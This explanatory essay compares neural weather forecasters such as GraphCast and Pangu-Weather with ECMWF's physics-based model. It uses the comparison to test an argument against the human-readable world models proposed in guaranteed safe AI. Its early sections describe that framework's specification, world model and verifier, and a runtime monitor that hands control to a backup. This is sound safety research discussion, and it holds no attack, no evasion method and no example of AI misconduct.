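# Learned weather models and numerical weather prediction: what the contest shows about explicit world models

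## What does the argument from weather forecasting claim?

For about seventy years, weather services have made forecasts by solving the equations of the atmosphere on large computers. Between 2022 and 2026, neural networks trained on records of past weather first matched those forecasts and then often beat them. The World Economic Forum (2023) reported that GraphCast, a Google DeepMind system, did better on 90% of 1,380 measures. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) reports that forecasting centres have begun to adopt such networks.

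The result matters for AI safety because some safety proposals rely on models of the world that people can read and check. Meteorologists had very good models of this kind, but neural networks that nobody can read in the same way outperformed those models.

### Two kinds of forecaster

Physics-based forecasting, also called numerical weather prediction, begins with an estimate of the current temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a grid covering the globe. A computer then approximates the solution of the differential equations that govern air, land and ocean to move these values forward a few minutes at a time. Many processes, such as rain forming inside a cloud, are too small for the grid. *Accurate, Efficient, and Explainable Deep Learning Approaches for Environmental Science Problems* (2026) explains that modellers replace them with empirical or simplified formulas.

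A learned forecaster also predicts the atmosphere's state in steps of hours, but its developers don't program in equations of motion. They train a neural network on decades of past weather, adjusting its millions of parameters until its output comes close to what the atmosphere did next. In a course handout, *Pre-read for Wednesday, February 21* (2024), the sociologist Matt Salganik corrected his own contrast between machine learning and "dynamical models". Both kinds of forecaster use a rule to compute the atmosphere's next state from its current one, but they differ in where the rule comes from.

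Physics-based and learned models also improve in different ways. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues point out in *Learning skillful medium range global weather forecasting*, which presents GraphCast, that more computing power makes a physics-based forecast more accurate, but past weather data does not directly improve the model. A learned model's skill comes mainly from past weather data.

Numerical and learned weather models are both world models, meaning that they predict what will happen in some part of the world, including the results of actions where this applies. An explicit world model consists of equations, rules or code that a person can read and check. In a learned world model, the content is in parameters fitted to data during training.

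Two terms are enough to read most comparisons between them. Lead time is how far ahead a forecast looks, so a forecast made on Monday for Thursday has a lead time of three days. RMSE, the root mean square error, measures the typical size of a forecast's errors. If the errors at N places are e₁ to e_N, then

RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + e_N²) / N).

Squaring makes large misses count for more. A forecast that is off by 2 degrees in each of four cities has an RMSE of 2 degrees. A forecast that is exactly right in three of them and off by 4 degrees in the fourth has the same RMSE, although its average miss is only 1 degree.

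### Guaranteed safe AI

The proposals at issue belong to a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, introduced the term in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They object that developers mostly test an AI system, find examples of bad behaviour and patch them, although no one can test every input or every situation in which the system will run. They want a quantitative guarantee instead, like those regulators expect for aircraft or nuclear plants, and they propose to get it from three components.

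The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects on the world are acceptable. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world, and it predicts what would follow from a given output of the system. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, names electrical grids as one use of the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Suppose an AI system proposes an hour-by-hour schedule for a region's power stations. The specification might require that no transmission line ever carry more than its rated load. The world model would contain the equations for power flow and some account of how demand can vary. The verifier would then try to prove that the chance of an overload under this schedule is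 below, say, one in a million, and only a schedule with such a proof would be used on the grid.

In symbols, with M for the world model, a for the AI's output and ε for the risk that people are willing to accept, the verifier establishes

P_M(a leads to a breach of the specification) ≤ ε.

The subscript means that the probability is the one M assigns, and M may be wrong. If the model of demand omits the possibility that a heat wave sets every air conditioner running at once, the line can burn out even though the proof is correct. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI researcher and a critic of the approach, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a proof only replaces one problem with another, because someone must now show that the world model matches the world. Ammann grants that the guarantees are about a model. Part of the reply is to add a monitor that compares incoming data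 with the model's predictions while the system runs and hands control to a more cautious backup when the two diverge. This helps, but the proof is still about the model. The scheme is only as good as its world model, so evidence about which kinds of world model succeed is evidence about the scheme.

It would be wrong to picture the world model as necessarily a book of equations. Dalrymple and colleagues set out a scale of six levels, and order them by how much safety each would give if someone managed to build it:

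- **Level 0.** There is no separate world model. Assumptions about the world are buried in the AI's training data and in the details of its construction.
- **Level 1.** A trained black-box simulator serves as the world model.
- **Level 2.** A machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, meaning models that spell out what causes what and with what probability. People test the generator by checking that it gives enough weight to models that humans have already made, such as those in the scientific literature.
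- **Level 3.** The world model is one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps drafted with the help of machine learning, and human experts in the field have audited all of it.
- **Level 4.** The model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics.
- **Level 5.** The guarantee covers every possible world, and so needs no world model at all.

The safety rating therefore rises at every level, from Level 0 to Level 5. Difficulty rises a little less evenly, but Level 5 is clearly very hard to achieve, since few useful systems would be safe in every possible world.

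GraphCast would be at Level 1 if someone used it this way. A physics-based weather model is closer to Level 3, because experts can read its code and argue over each formula. It falls well short of Level 4 because nobody has derived all its stand-in formulas for clouds and rain from basic physics. The family therefore allows learned models, and models can be more or less explicit. Ammann allows that a world model might contain small neural networks as parts. In the online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defender of the approach went further and suggested that one could train a black-box model to predict only the quantities in the definition of harm, but added that people might not trust the result very much.

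The more ambitious versions do require legibility. David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, ran a programme on the subject at ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. One of the founding beliefs in Dalrymple's *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI* (2024) is that it will eventually be possible to build "mathematically robust, human-auditable models" of the physical phenomena and the "social affordances" on which human flourishing depends. Affordances here are roughly the things that a social setting makes it possible for people to do, so these models would cover much more than a weather model does.

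### The bitter lesson

The other half of the argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods able to use ever more computation clearly outperform others in the end, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who treat the available computing power as fixed can improve their systems only by building in what they know about the subject. This works for a while and is satisfying, but then progress plateaus, and a cruder method that can use far more computation does better.

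Sutton's first example is chess. Most computer chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game's special structure into their programs. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied instead on massive, deep search through possible moves, helped by special hardware. Sutton says the losing researchers took it badly and objected that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people played. He tells similar stories about Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

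Sutton's essay does not mention weather, and its argument fits forecasting imperfectly. Sutton criticizes the habit of building in "how we think we think", such as a chess master's intuitions or a linguist's phonemes. The equations of fluid motion are a different sort of knowledge, because physicists have tested them and they hold whether or not people find them intuitive. Physics-based forecasting has also always used a lot of computation. Salganik cites a ten-billion-fold increase in computing power between ENIAC, which ran some of the earliest computer forecasts around 1950, and a forecasting supercomputer of about 2000. On one reading, physics-based forecasting is itself a method that scaled. Sutton also concedes that using human knowledge need not conflict with using computation, though he says it tends to in practice.

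Still, the resemblance is clear. People spent decades building knowledge into a system, and then a general learning method with enough data and computing power caught up in a few years.

### The argument, premise by premise

Salganik comes closest to having put the argument in writing. The handout asks students to read GraphCast as another instance of the bitter lesson, and then to wonder whether other fields could "leapfrog" the slow work of finding the equations and go straight to learning. Its main example is economic forecasting, and it says nothing about AI safety. It is also tentative: Salganik doubts, for instance, that a model like GraphCast could project the climate under rising carbon dioxide, where conditions move away from those in the record. Alvaro Sanchez-Gonzalez, one of GraphCast's authors, made a general case for learned simulators in a 2024 talk, *Applying AI to complex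 simulation problems in the physical sciences*. Engineered simulators, according to the slides, are "only as accurate as the designer", while learned ones are as accurate as the available data. Critics of guaranteed safe AI, for their part, have attacked its world models at length without bringing up the weather. Nobody seems to have joined these pieces into one sustained argument, so the following version is a reconstruction:

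1. Weather was a favourable case for explicit world models. Scientists knew the governing equations, had worked on the models for decades and had supercomputers to run them on.
2. Learned models overtook the explicit ones within a few years.
3. Safety guarantees need models of fields that are harder to write down than the atmosphere.
4. So explicit world models will be uncompetitive in those fields.

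The argument is that if explicit models could not keep their lead in weather forecasting, where they had every advantage, it would be odd to expect them to lead in harder fields such as biology or the behaviour of institutions. This is an induction from a single case, and each step can fail separately.

History supports the claim that weather was favourable (premise 1). According to Salganik, the relevant laws were already known around 1900, when Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed to calculate the weather from them. Lewis Fry Richardson tried it by hand in the 1910s, but he had too little data and could not calculate as fast as the weather changed. Satellites and computers later removed most of both obstacles. But the premise also assumes that the losing model was explicit, and those simplified formulas for small processes make that unclear. Settling the question requires looking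 at how a physics-based forecast works, and how much of it is written-down physics and how much is tuning.

Until quite recently, most people in the field would have been surprised that learned models overtook the explicit ones (premise 2). *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations* (2020) reported a network that was only roughly on par with physics-based models run at much lower resolution. At that time, operational forecasting used learning only for the statistical correction of finished forecasts, and some researchers doubted that a neural network could encode such complex physics at all. Three years later Matthew Chantry, who coordinated machine learning at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), told the Financial Times, in remarks reproduced by OODA Loop, that progress had come "far sooner and more impressively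 than we expected even two years ago".

How well this premise supports the argument depends on how networks such as GraphCast and its rival, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, forecast without solving equations, and on which forecasts they beat and by what margin. It also depends on whether they really did without physics, since a physics-based system helped to make the record they were trained on. Finally, it depends on how they handle weather without precedent, for which Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026) that ECMWF's physics-based forecast still does better.

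Premise 3, that the fields that matter for safety are harder to write down, is openly disputed. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, replied in the discussion under Dickson's essay that the fundamental laws behind everyday phenomena are complete, and that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in them. Another commenter answered that the steps from basic physics up to useful models are local and improvised, and that models based on higher-level observation usually have lower error than models built up from basic physics. The commenter had water and semiconductors in mind, but the same point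 applied to clouds is nearly the weather argument.

Dickson's side seems stronger where people and other people's software are involved. One participant asked how anyone would prove that a program never triggers an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet, when the proof would need a model of that server and of everything else the program might interact with. Ammann claims only that the approach suits domains that have a solid science and are not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains, and rules out chatbots. By that standard the atmosphere, which is chaotic, would be a poor candidate, so premise 3 depends on how closely weather resembles the fields where people want guarantees.

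The word "uncompetitive" in conclusion (4) is ambiguous, because a model can lose a forecasting contest and still be the better one to prove theorems about. Critics answer that a model that forecasts much worse cannot be much use for proofs. In the discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic called it "totally unworkable" to build by hand an interpretable world model that predicts as well as the AI it is meant to check, even with vast amounts of AI labour. A defender replied that the model need not be handmade or predict as well as the AI, because it only has to get the variables in the safety specification right. For example, engineers can show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's climate.

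The critic was not persuaded, because almost anything in the world can affect a safety variable by some route. The critic's example is a world model that cannot tell malicious code from harmless code and so would have to forbid all code. Both sides are right about their own examples, because a bridge's specification involves little of the rest of the world and a computer network's involves a great deal. The step to the conclusion is safest for specifications like the network's.

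That step raises two further questions. The first is whether a more accurate forecaster is a better basis for a guarantee, or whether soundness matters more. A model is sound if everything it states is true, even if it states little. The second is whether explicit models must take as much work to build as they did when people wrote every line. In the remark about the designer, Sanchez-Gonzalez assumes a human one. Ammann expects AI systems to do much of the drafting, reasoning that the bitter lesson counts against hard-coded heuristics but not against explicit models found by learning and search.

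## How does a physics-based forecast work, and how explicit is it?

Researchers usually compare learned forecasters with the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), ECMWF's physics-based model. ECMWF publishes the model's equations and constants, so outsiders can check how much of it is physical law.

The IFS still follows Bjerknes's two-step plan, which Lynch recounts in *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* (2007). The first step uses observations to work out the present state of the atmosphere, and the second uses the laws of motion to calculate how that state will change.

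### From observations to an analysis

Observations reach ECMWF from satellites, weather stations, ships, buoys, balloons and aircraft, but there are too few of them to fill the grid. In 2013, according to Isaksen's *Data assimilation at ECMWF* (2013), the centre had 11 to 13 million observations, twice a day, with which to correct 80 million model variables. It therefore never starts from a blank map. It takes a short forecast from the previous cycle and corrects it with the new observations. This is data assimilation, and the corrected state is the analysis:

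x_a = x_b + K(y − H x_b)

Here x_a is the analysis, x_b the short forecast and y the observations. H converts the model's variables into what the instruments would have measured. For a satellite, which measures radiation, H computes the radiation that the forecast temperatures and humidities would produce. The term in brackets is the mismatch between observation and forecast, and K sets how much of it to add to the forecast.

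K depends on how large each source's errors tend to be. For a single temperature, K is the forecast's error variance divided by the sum of the forecast's and the observation's error variances. Suppose the short forecast gives 10 degrees, a thermometer reads 12, and the two have equal error variances. Then K = 0.5, and the analysis is 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 degrees. If the forecast's error variance were three times the thermometer's, K would be 0.75 and the analysis would be 11.5 degrees.

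With many variables K becomes a matrix. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) gives it as

K = BHᵀ(HBHᵀ + R)⁻¹,

where B holds the variances and covariances of the forecast's errors and R those of the observations' errors. The covariances let one thermometer correct places that have none. Say the forecast is also 10 degrees in the next town, and its errors there have the same variance and a correlation of 0.8 with those in the first. The same reading of 12 then raises the next town's temperature by 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 degrees.

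ECMWF reaches the same result by a search, because its matrices are enormous. The search looks for the state with the smallest penalty, which is the sum of the squared distances from the forecast and from the observations, each divided by its error variance. In the first example the penalty is (x − 10)²/σ² + (x − 12)²/σ², which is smallest at 11. For the noon analysis, ECMWF uses observations from 9 in the morning to 9 in the evening, runs the model through those twelve hours, and compares it with each observation at about the time of measurement. It does four rounds of comparison and correction. The equations of motion therefore help to estimate the current weather as well as to forecast it.

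A bad starting state can ruin a forecast even when the equations are right. Richardson calculated by hand that the surface pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, but the real pressure hardly changed. Lynch repeated the calculation on a computer and got the same figure. After he filtered the starting data to bring the winds and pressures into balance, the predicted change was less than 1 hectopascal.

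ECMWF made ERA5 by applying the same procedure to old observations. It ran one fixed version of its assimilation system through decades of archived measurements, one time window after another, and kept the analyses. The version was fixed because a software upgrade partway through could look like a change in the weather. The resulting dataset, called a reanalysis, has a value for every variable at every point on a grid with a spacing of about 30 km. Where nobody took a measurement nearby, the value comes largely from the short forecast. Going by figures in ECMWF slides (2026), ERA5 took about as much computing as 83,000 of the centre's high-resolution forecasts. Most learned forecasters train on ERA5.

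### Equations on a grid

From the analysis, the model moves forward in steps. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, list the laws involved, to which the IFS adds an equation for water vapour:

- The momentum equations determine how the wind speeds up, slows down and turns, given the differences in pressure and the earth's rotation.
- Conservation of mass determines where air accumulates or thins out, and so how the surface pressure changes.
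- The energy equation determines the temperature, which rises when air is compressed or absorbs heat and falls when it expands.
- The moisture equation keeps account of the water vapour.
- The gas law ties pressure, density and temperature together, so that any two of them give the third.

Much of the work is calculating how the wind carries heat, moisture and momentum. If the wind blows from the west at 10 metres per second, and the air is 1 degree warmer for every 100 km further west, the temperature at a fixed point rises by 0.36 degrees an hour. The computer does this kind of calculation for wind, temperature and moisture at every grid point on each of 137 levels, then repeats it from the new values.

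Even here, the model's operational version simplifies by assuming that the pressure at any height balances the weight of the air above, instead of solving the full momentum equation for vertical motion. This approximation is excellent for a weather system a thousand kilometres across but poor inside a thunderstorm.

The larger departure from pure law shows in the moisture equation, which ECMWF's manual writes, apart from details of the time step, as

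∂q/∂t + A(q) = P_q + K_q.

Here q is the amount of water vapour, A(q) is its transport by the wind, and K_q is horizontal diffusion. P_q represents the effect of processes too small for the grid to resolve, such as condensation in clouds or mixing by small eddies. The equations for wind and temperature also have P terms. The approximate formulas used to calculate the P terms are called parametrizations.

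### Rain from a formula with two constants

Cloud droplets collide, merge and eventually fall as rain. No global model can follow the droplets. In 1969 the meteorologist Edwin Kessler proposed a formula in their place, which uses only the mass of cloud water in a cubic metre of air:

rate of rain formation = k × (cloud water − a) if cloud water exceeds a, and otherwise zero.

Kessler set k at 0.001 per second and a at 0.5 grams per cubic metre. A cloud with 0.4 grams of water per cubic metre therefore makes no rain, and one with 1.5 grams turns 0.06 grams into rain in the first minute. A second formula covers the droplets that falling raindrops sweep up. A threshold makes physical sense, since droplets have to grow before they merge readily. But no law of physics sets it at half a gram, and both constants can be tuned.

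*Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?* (Lamb, 2026) shows how much the tuning matters. While studying whether AI agents can improve such formulas, Lamb refitted Kessler's constants to detailed simulations of colliding droplets. The best k was 0.065 times the original, and the best a was 1.82 times the original. With these values, the cloud with 1.5 grams starts making rain about 26 times more slowly. On simulations held back from the fitting, the measure of error fell from 3.99 to 0.78. For a much more elaborate scheme with eight tuned constants, it fell from 1.46 to 0.27.

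Kessler's constants may still be right for the models that use them, since modellers calibrate such schemes for particular conditions, and a formula that does well alone may do worse inside a full model. The study also had to fit simulated data, because nobody can yet observe droplets merging inside a cloud over time. Even so, Lamb reports that atmospheric models regularly use all four schemes in the study, including Kessler's.

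The IFS has constants of this sort throughout its cloud scheme. According to ECMWF's manual, all snow in the scheme falls at 1 metre per second and cloud ice at 0.13, and snowflakes collect 30% of the cloud droplets in their path. The model still uses Kessler's formulation, with an exponent of 0.5777, for snow that turns directly into vapour, although a version "with a more physical basis" is waiting to be tested. Other parametrizations stay closer to basic physics. Bauer and colleagues put radiation in this group, but say the tall, narrow updraughts of storm clouds need cruder treatment.

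The parametrized part of the IFS produces its forecasts of rainfall, cloud cover and the temperature two metres above the ground, which are most of what people want from a forecast.

The model is therefore part physical law and part fitted formula. All of it is explicit in that someone can read it, though Bauer and colleagues describe codes of millions of lines, which no one person could check in full. Being able to read the formulas is useful even when they are fitted. In earlier versions of the IFS, too many showers rained out in one place instead of drifting from the sea over the land. ECMWF's *Model configurations* explains that, for the version of May 2026, developers passed some of that rain to another part of the code, where the wind can carry it, and showers now reach further inland. The developers could trace the fault to the formula responsible, which is much harder to do with the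 parameters of a neural network.

But we can read a formula without knowing how wrong it can be. No one has proved a bound on the error of the IFS's forecasts. A proof would need, among much else, a limit on how wrong each fitted formula can be in clouds that nobody has measured. Meteorologists trust the model because of its record, which they build by comparing forecasts with the actual weather every day. That record can justify saying that large errors are rare, but not that they are impossible. This also weakens the first premise of the weather argument. Meteorologists had the laws, but learned forecasters outperformed a combination of laws and approximations, and we can't tell from the contest alone which of the two held the forecasts back.

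### The ensemble and the limit set by chaos

Since no analysis is exact, ECMWF runs the forecast 51 times, out to 15 days. One run, the control, starts from the best estimate. The other 50 start from slightly altered states, and random changes to the parametrizations represent errors in the model. If 36 of the 51 runs predict rain for a town, the forecast chance of rain is about 70%. Forecasters check such probabilities by counting whether it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance. The actual weather can still fall outside the range of the ensemble, because all 51 runs share one set of equations.

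HRES, the forecast used in most comparisons with learned models, was for years a separate single run on a finer grid than the ensemble's. ECMWF later refined the ensemble's grid to 9 km and made the ensemble's control run identical to HRES. It removed the duplication in May 2026 and now calls the old HRES the ensemble control (ECMWF, 2026, *Description of the upgrade*). A learned model that beats HRES has beaten a single forecast without probabilities, which is easier than beating the ensemble.

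Forecasters run ensembles because the atmosphere is chaotic. Henri Poincaré recognized early in the twentieth century that tiny differences at the start can lead to very different outcomes, and Edward Lorenz later worked out what this means for the atmosphere. If errors doubled every two days, halving the error in the analysis would extend the useful forecast by only two days, and another two days would require halving it again. In the real atmosphere the gain is smaller, because errors in the smallest motions grow and spread to larger ones.

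Forecast errors can travel far. Bauer and colleagues describe a six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 that went badly wrong, and trace much of the error to the tropical eastern Pacific, where wind measurements were scarce. When they reran the forecast and kept that region close to the analysis, about half of the error over Europe disappeared.

By one estimate, the limit of prediction is hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for accurate forecasts of high-impact weather, about a month for large-scale weather patterns, and about a season for unusual states of the global circulation. These limits come from the atmosphere, so they apply to learned models too.

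### Progress, and what it cost

Within those limits, physics-based forecasting has improved steadily for decades. Bauer and colleagues found that forecasts three to ten days ahead gained about one day of lead time per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020) reports that one-week forecasts had become about as good as three-day forecasts were in 1980.

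Computing power grew about tenfold every five years from the 1980s, or a hundredfold in the decade it took to gain each extra day of forecast. Satellites, data assimilation and parametrizations improved over the same period, and Bauer and colleagues say that the contributions are hard to separate. Halving the grid spacing gives four times as many columns of air and usually requires a time step about half as long, so the work grows roughly eightfold. In 2015 ECMWF performed about 40 billion column calculations in two and a half hours, twice a day, on one of the world's largest computers. According to ECMWF's 2026 slides, a single HRES forecast takes 600,000 times the computing resources of one from a trained network.

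Lynch writes that a century ago forecasters relied on experience, memory and rules of thumb. Numerical prediction replaced these, so it is an awkward example of the hand-built knowledge in Sutton's essay. Its history also includes a small example of Sutton's bitter lesson. For the first computer forecasts in 1950, Jule Charney simplified the equations to remove fast waves that would have required impossibly short time steps, and ENIAC still took about 24 hours to forecast 24 hours ahead. By the 1970s, supercomputers could handle the full equations, and his simplification was no longer necessary. Sutton's description fits the parametrizations better, because experts devise them one process at a time, and Lamb notes that turning new understanding into a working scheme often takes years.

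One of the older forecasting methods resembled learning from data. Britain's Meteorological Office kept an Index of Weather Maps, which sorted old charts into types so that a forecaster could find a past day like the present one and see what had followed. Richardson objected that astronomers do not predict the planets by assuming that history repeats itself. He was right about the index, which gave forecasters only a sparse record to search by eye. Forecasting with equations worked better than forecasting from past weather in that first contest, but there was no ERA5 then and no computer that could learn from it.

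## How do Pangu-Weather and GraphCast forecast without solving equations?

Pangu-Weather and GraphCast both learned from ERA5 and appeared as preprints in the last two months of 2022. Each is in effect a very long formula, with tens of millions of parameters, that turns the weather at one moment into the weather some hours later. Neither searches past weather records for a day like the present one, as forecasters did with the Index of Weather Maps. Newer models have since replaced them but keep much of their design.

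### GraphCast

GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere, the current one and the one six hours earlier, and calculates the state six hours ahead. In the notation of Lam and colleagues, slightly simplified, one step is

X(t+1) = X(t) + G(X(t), X(t−1)),

where X is a state, t counts six-hour steps and G is the neural network. The network therefore calculates only the change. If G were always zero, the forecast would be that the weather stays as it is. For a longer forecast, GraphCast takes its own output as the newest state and repeats the step. Forty repetitions give ten days. In early experiments two input states worked better than one, while a third helped too little to justify the extra memory.

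A single state in GraphCast has five variables at the surface: temperature, two components of wind, pressure and precipitation. At each of 37 levels higher up, it has six: temperature, humidity, three components of wind, and geopotential, which measures how high a given pressure lies. Each point on the map therefore has 5 + 6 × 37 = 227 values. The map has 721 × 1,440 = 1,038,240 points, so the whole state has 227 × 1,038,240 = 235,680,480 values. For each point, the network also receives information it doesn't need to forecast, such as the time of day and year, the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, the height of the ground, and whether the point is land or sea.

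The calculation has three stages. An encoder moves the information from the map to a coarser mesh, a processor passes information between the mesh points, and a decoder moves the result back to the map.

GraphCast uses a mesh because the points on a grid of latitudes and longitudes crowd together near the poles. Its designers started from an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces, and fitted it to the globe. They split every triangle into four and pushed the new corners out to the sphere, which gave 42 corners. After six rounds of splitting, there were 40,962 corners, spaced fairly evenly at a little over 100 km. The encoder gives each corner a list of 512 numbers that summarizes the weather at the map points around it. Training also determines what these numbers represent.

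The processor then runs 16 rounds of what engineers call message passing. In each round, every connection between two corners produces a message, and every corner updates its list:

message = f(connection, sender, receiver)

new list = old list + g(old list, sum of incoming messages)

Here f and g are small neural networks. Each multiplies its inputs by fitted weights, passes the results through a fixed curve and multiplies them by fitted weights again. Each round has its own f and g, which apply everywhere on earth. A physics-based model also updates each point from its neighbours, and Lam and colleagues compare networks of this kind to equation solvers. But the IFS uses the laws of motion to calculate how a warm neighbour to the west affects a point, while GraphCast uses the fitted weights in f and g.

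If the corners were connected only to their nearest neighbours, information would travel less than 2,000 km in 16 rounds. GraphCast therefore keeps the connections from every stage of the splitting, including those of the original icosahedron, which are about 7,000 km long. The long connections can carry information across an ocean in one round, while the short ones carry local detail.

Finally, the decoder gives each map point the information from the three corners of the triangle around it, and another small network turns this into 227 changes. A ten-day forecast takes less than a minute on one TPU, Google's AI chip.

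### Training GraphCast

Training requires a single number, the loss, that measures how bad a forecast is. GraphCast's loss is an average over starting dates, forecast steps and map points i of

Σⱼ sⱼ wⱼ aᵢ (forecastᵢⱼ − ERA5ᵢⱼ)²,

where j runs over the 227 variables.

The factor aᵢ is the area of the map cell, so the smaller cells near the poles count for less. The factor sⱼ divides the squared error by the variance of each variable's six-hour changes, which puts different units on one scale. If temperature typically changes by 2 degrees in six hours, an error of 1 degree counts as (1/2)² = 0.25. An error of 1 hectopascal counts the same if pressure typically changes by 2 hectopascals in that time.

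The last factor, wⱼ, reflects a judgement about how much each error matters. For the upper air, Lam and colleagues made it proportional to pressure, so an error at 500 hectopascals, in the middle of the atmosphere, counts ten times as much as one at 50, in the stratosphere. At the surface, they gave temperature a weight of 1 and the other four variables 0.1 each. Levels at 50 hectopascals and higher altitudes make up only 0.66% of the total weight, and HRES tended to be more accurate there. Lam and colleagues later found that other weights improved the forecasts at these heights, so the weighting probably contributed to the weakness.

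At each update in training, the computer calculated how the loss would change if each of GraphCast's 36.7 million parameters moved slightly, then moved them all a little in the direction that lowered it. For the first 300,000 updates, the loss covered a single six-hour forecast. But a network that has only started from ERA5 data will do badly from the second step on, when it has to use its own flawed output. In the last 11,000 updates, GraphCast therefore forecast several steps in a row, first two and eventually twelve, or three days. The loss covered all of them, and the computer traced each error back through the preceding steps. Training used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 and took about four weeks on 32 TPUs.

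### Pangu-Weather

Pangu-Weather, described in *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023), starts from one weather state instead of GraphCast's two. It also predicts fewer variables, with four at the surface and five on each of 13 levels, or 69 numbers at each map point. It does not predict precipitation. The network is a transformer, the kind behind most language models, adapted from a version for images.

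Pangu-Weather first cuts the atmosphere into blocks, each four map points wide, four long and two levels deep, with flatter blocks for the surface. This leaves 8 × 360 × 181 = 521,280 blocks. The blocks then exchange information by attention, in which each block takes a weighted mixture of what the others contain. The weight that block i gives to block j is proportional to

exp(match between i and j + bᵢⱼ).

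The match depends on the current weather in the two blocks, and bᵢⱼ is a fitted term that depends only on their positions. Comparing every pair among the half a million blocks would take too much memory, so attention is limited to windows of at most 144 blocks. The windows shift by half their width from one layer to the next, so information can spread between them, and they wrap around the globe from east to west.

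Pangu-Weather adapts the image network to weather mainly by changing the term b. In the image network, b depends only on how far apart two blocks are, because a cat looks the same in any corner of a photograph. On a global weather map, however, neighbouring points at 60 degrees north are half as far apart from east to west as at the equator, and typical winds and temperatures vary with latitude and height. Bi and colleagues therefore fitted separate values of b for different latitudes and heights, and shared them across longitudes. This multiplied the number of these terms by 527 and made training converge faster.

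Pangu-Weather also uses as few steps as possible to limit the errors that build up from step to step. Bi and colleagues trained four separate networks, which forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. Each step uses the longest of these intervals that fits in the time remaining. A 56-hour forecast therefore takes two 24-hour steps, one 6-hour step and two 1-hour steps, for a total of five. A seven-day forecast takes 7 steps, while the hourly network alone would need 168.

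Using fewer steps helps because each step adds its own error to those it inherits. In an invented example, the hourly network is typically off by 0.1 degrees and the 24-hour network by 0.3. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the number of steps. After a week, the hourly chain is off by about 0.1 × √168 = 1.3 degrees and the daily chain by 0.3 × √7 = 0.8. If the errors are all in the same direction, they add up to 16.8 and 2.1 degrees. The atmosphere's chaos then enlarges these errors. The daily network makes a larger error per step but a smaller one over a full day, because training compared its output directly with the weather 24 hours later.

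This method can make forecasts for neighbouring hours inconsistent. The forecast for hour 24 comes from one step of one network, while the forecast for hour 23 comes from six steps of three other networks (6 + 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 1), and nothing makes the two agree. Bi and colleagues list this as a limitation.

Each of the four networks has about 64 million parameters and took about 16 days to train on 192 graphics chips. None had fully converged by then, so longer training would probably have improved the forecasts.

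### The knowledge that people built in

The designers of both models still put in a good deal of knowledge. They chose which variables to follow, at which levels, and how much each error should count. They built in the shape of the earth through GraphCast's mesh and Pangu-Weather's position terms. They also supplied maps of land, sea and mountains, and GraphCast receives the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, which comes from astronomy. *ArchesWeatherGen*, which presents a later learned forecaster, describes the usual approach as taking an architecture from computer vision and adding features that suit a spherical atmosphere.

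Neither network contains an equation of motion or a conservation law. In a GraphCast forecast, unlike an IFS forecast, air could appear from nothing, and the training loss would penalize this only as part of the ordinary error in pressure. The temperature of a layer of air largely determines its thickness, so temperature and geopotential have to match, but GraphCast forecasts them separately and nothing in its design makes them agree. The networks may still have learned such relations from ERA5, which a physics-based model helped to produce.

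*ArchesWeatherGen* gives two reasons for adding physical features to a network. They help the network generalize, and they make it easier to interpret because it more closely resembles a numerical model. The second reason seems weak for GraphCast. Its mesh shows which places can affect each other in one round of messages, but the effect itself depends on the parameters, which Google DeepMind has published along with the code.

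This fits Sutton's bitter lesson fairly well. The models' built-in knowledge is mostly about geometry and what forecasters care about, and they learn the rules for how air moves from data.

### Why the forecasts blur

Forecasts from the first learned weather models grow smoother with lead time, until storms and fronts look smeared on a map. This results from how the models were scored in training.

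Suppose a storm with winds of 20 metres per second will hit either town A or town B, with equal probability, and the other town will be calm. A forecaster who picks A has no error half the time. The other half, the forecast is wrong by 20 in both towns and the squared errors add up to 400 + 400 = 800, so the average is 400. A forecaster who predicts 10 in both towns is certain to be wrong, but the total squared error is always lower, at 100 + 100 = 200. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a sharp forecast of a misplaced storm is penalised both where the storm hits and where it was wrongly predicted.

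In general, if the possible outcomes have a mean m and a variance V, a forecast c has an average squared error of

V + (c − m)²,

which is smallest when c = m. A network that minimizes squared error will therefore move towards the average of all the weather that could follow, and an average of many sharp maps is a blurred map.

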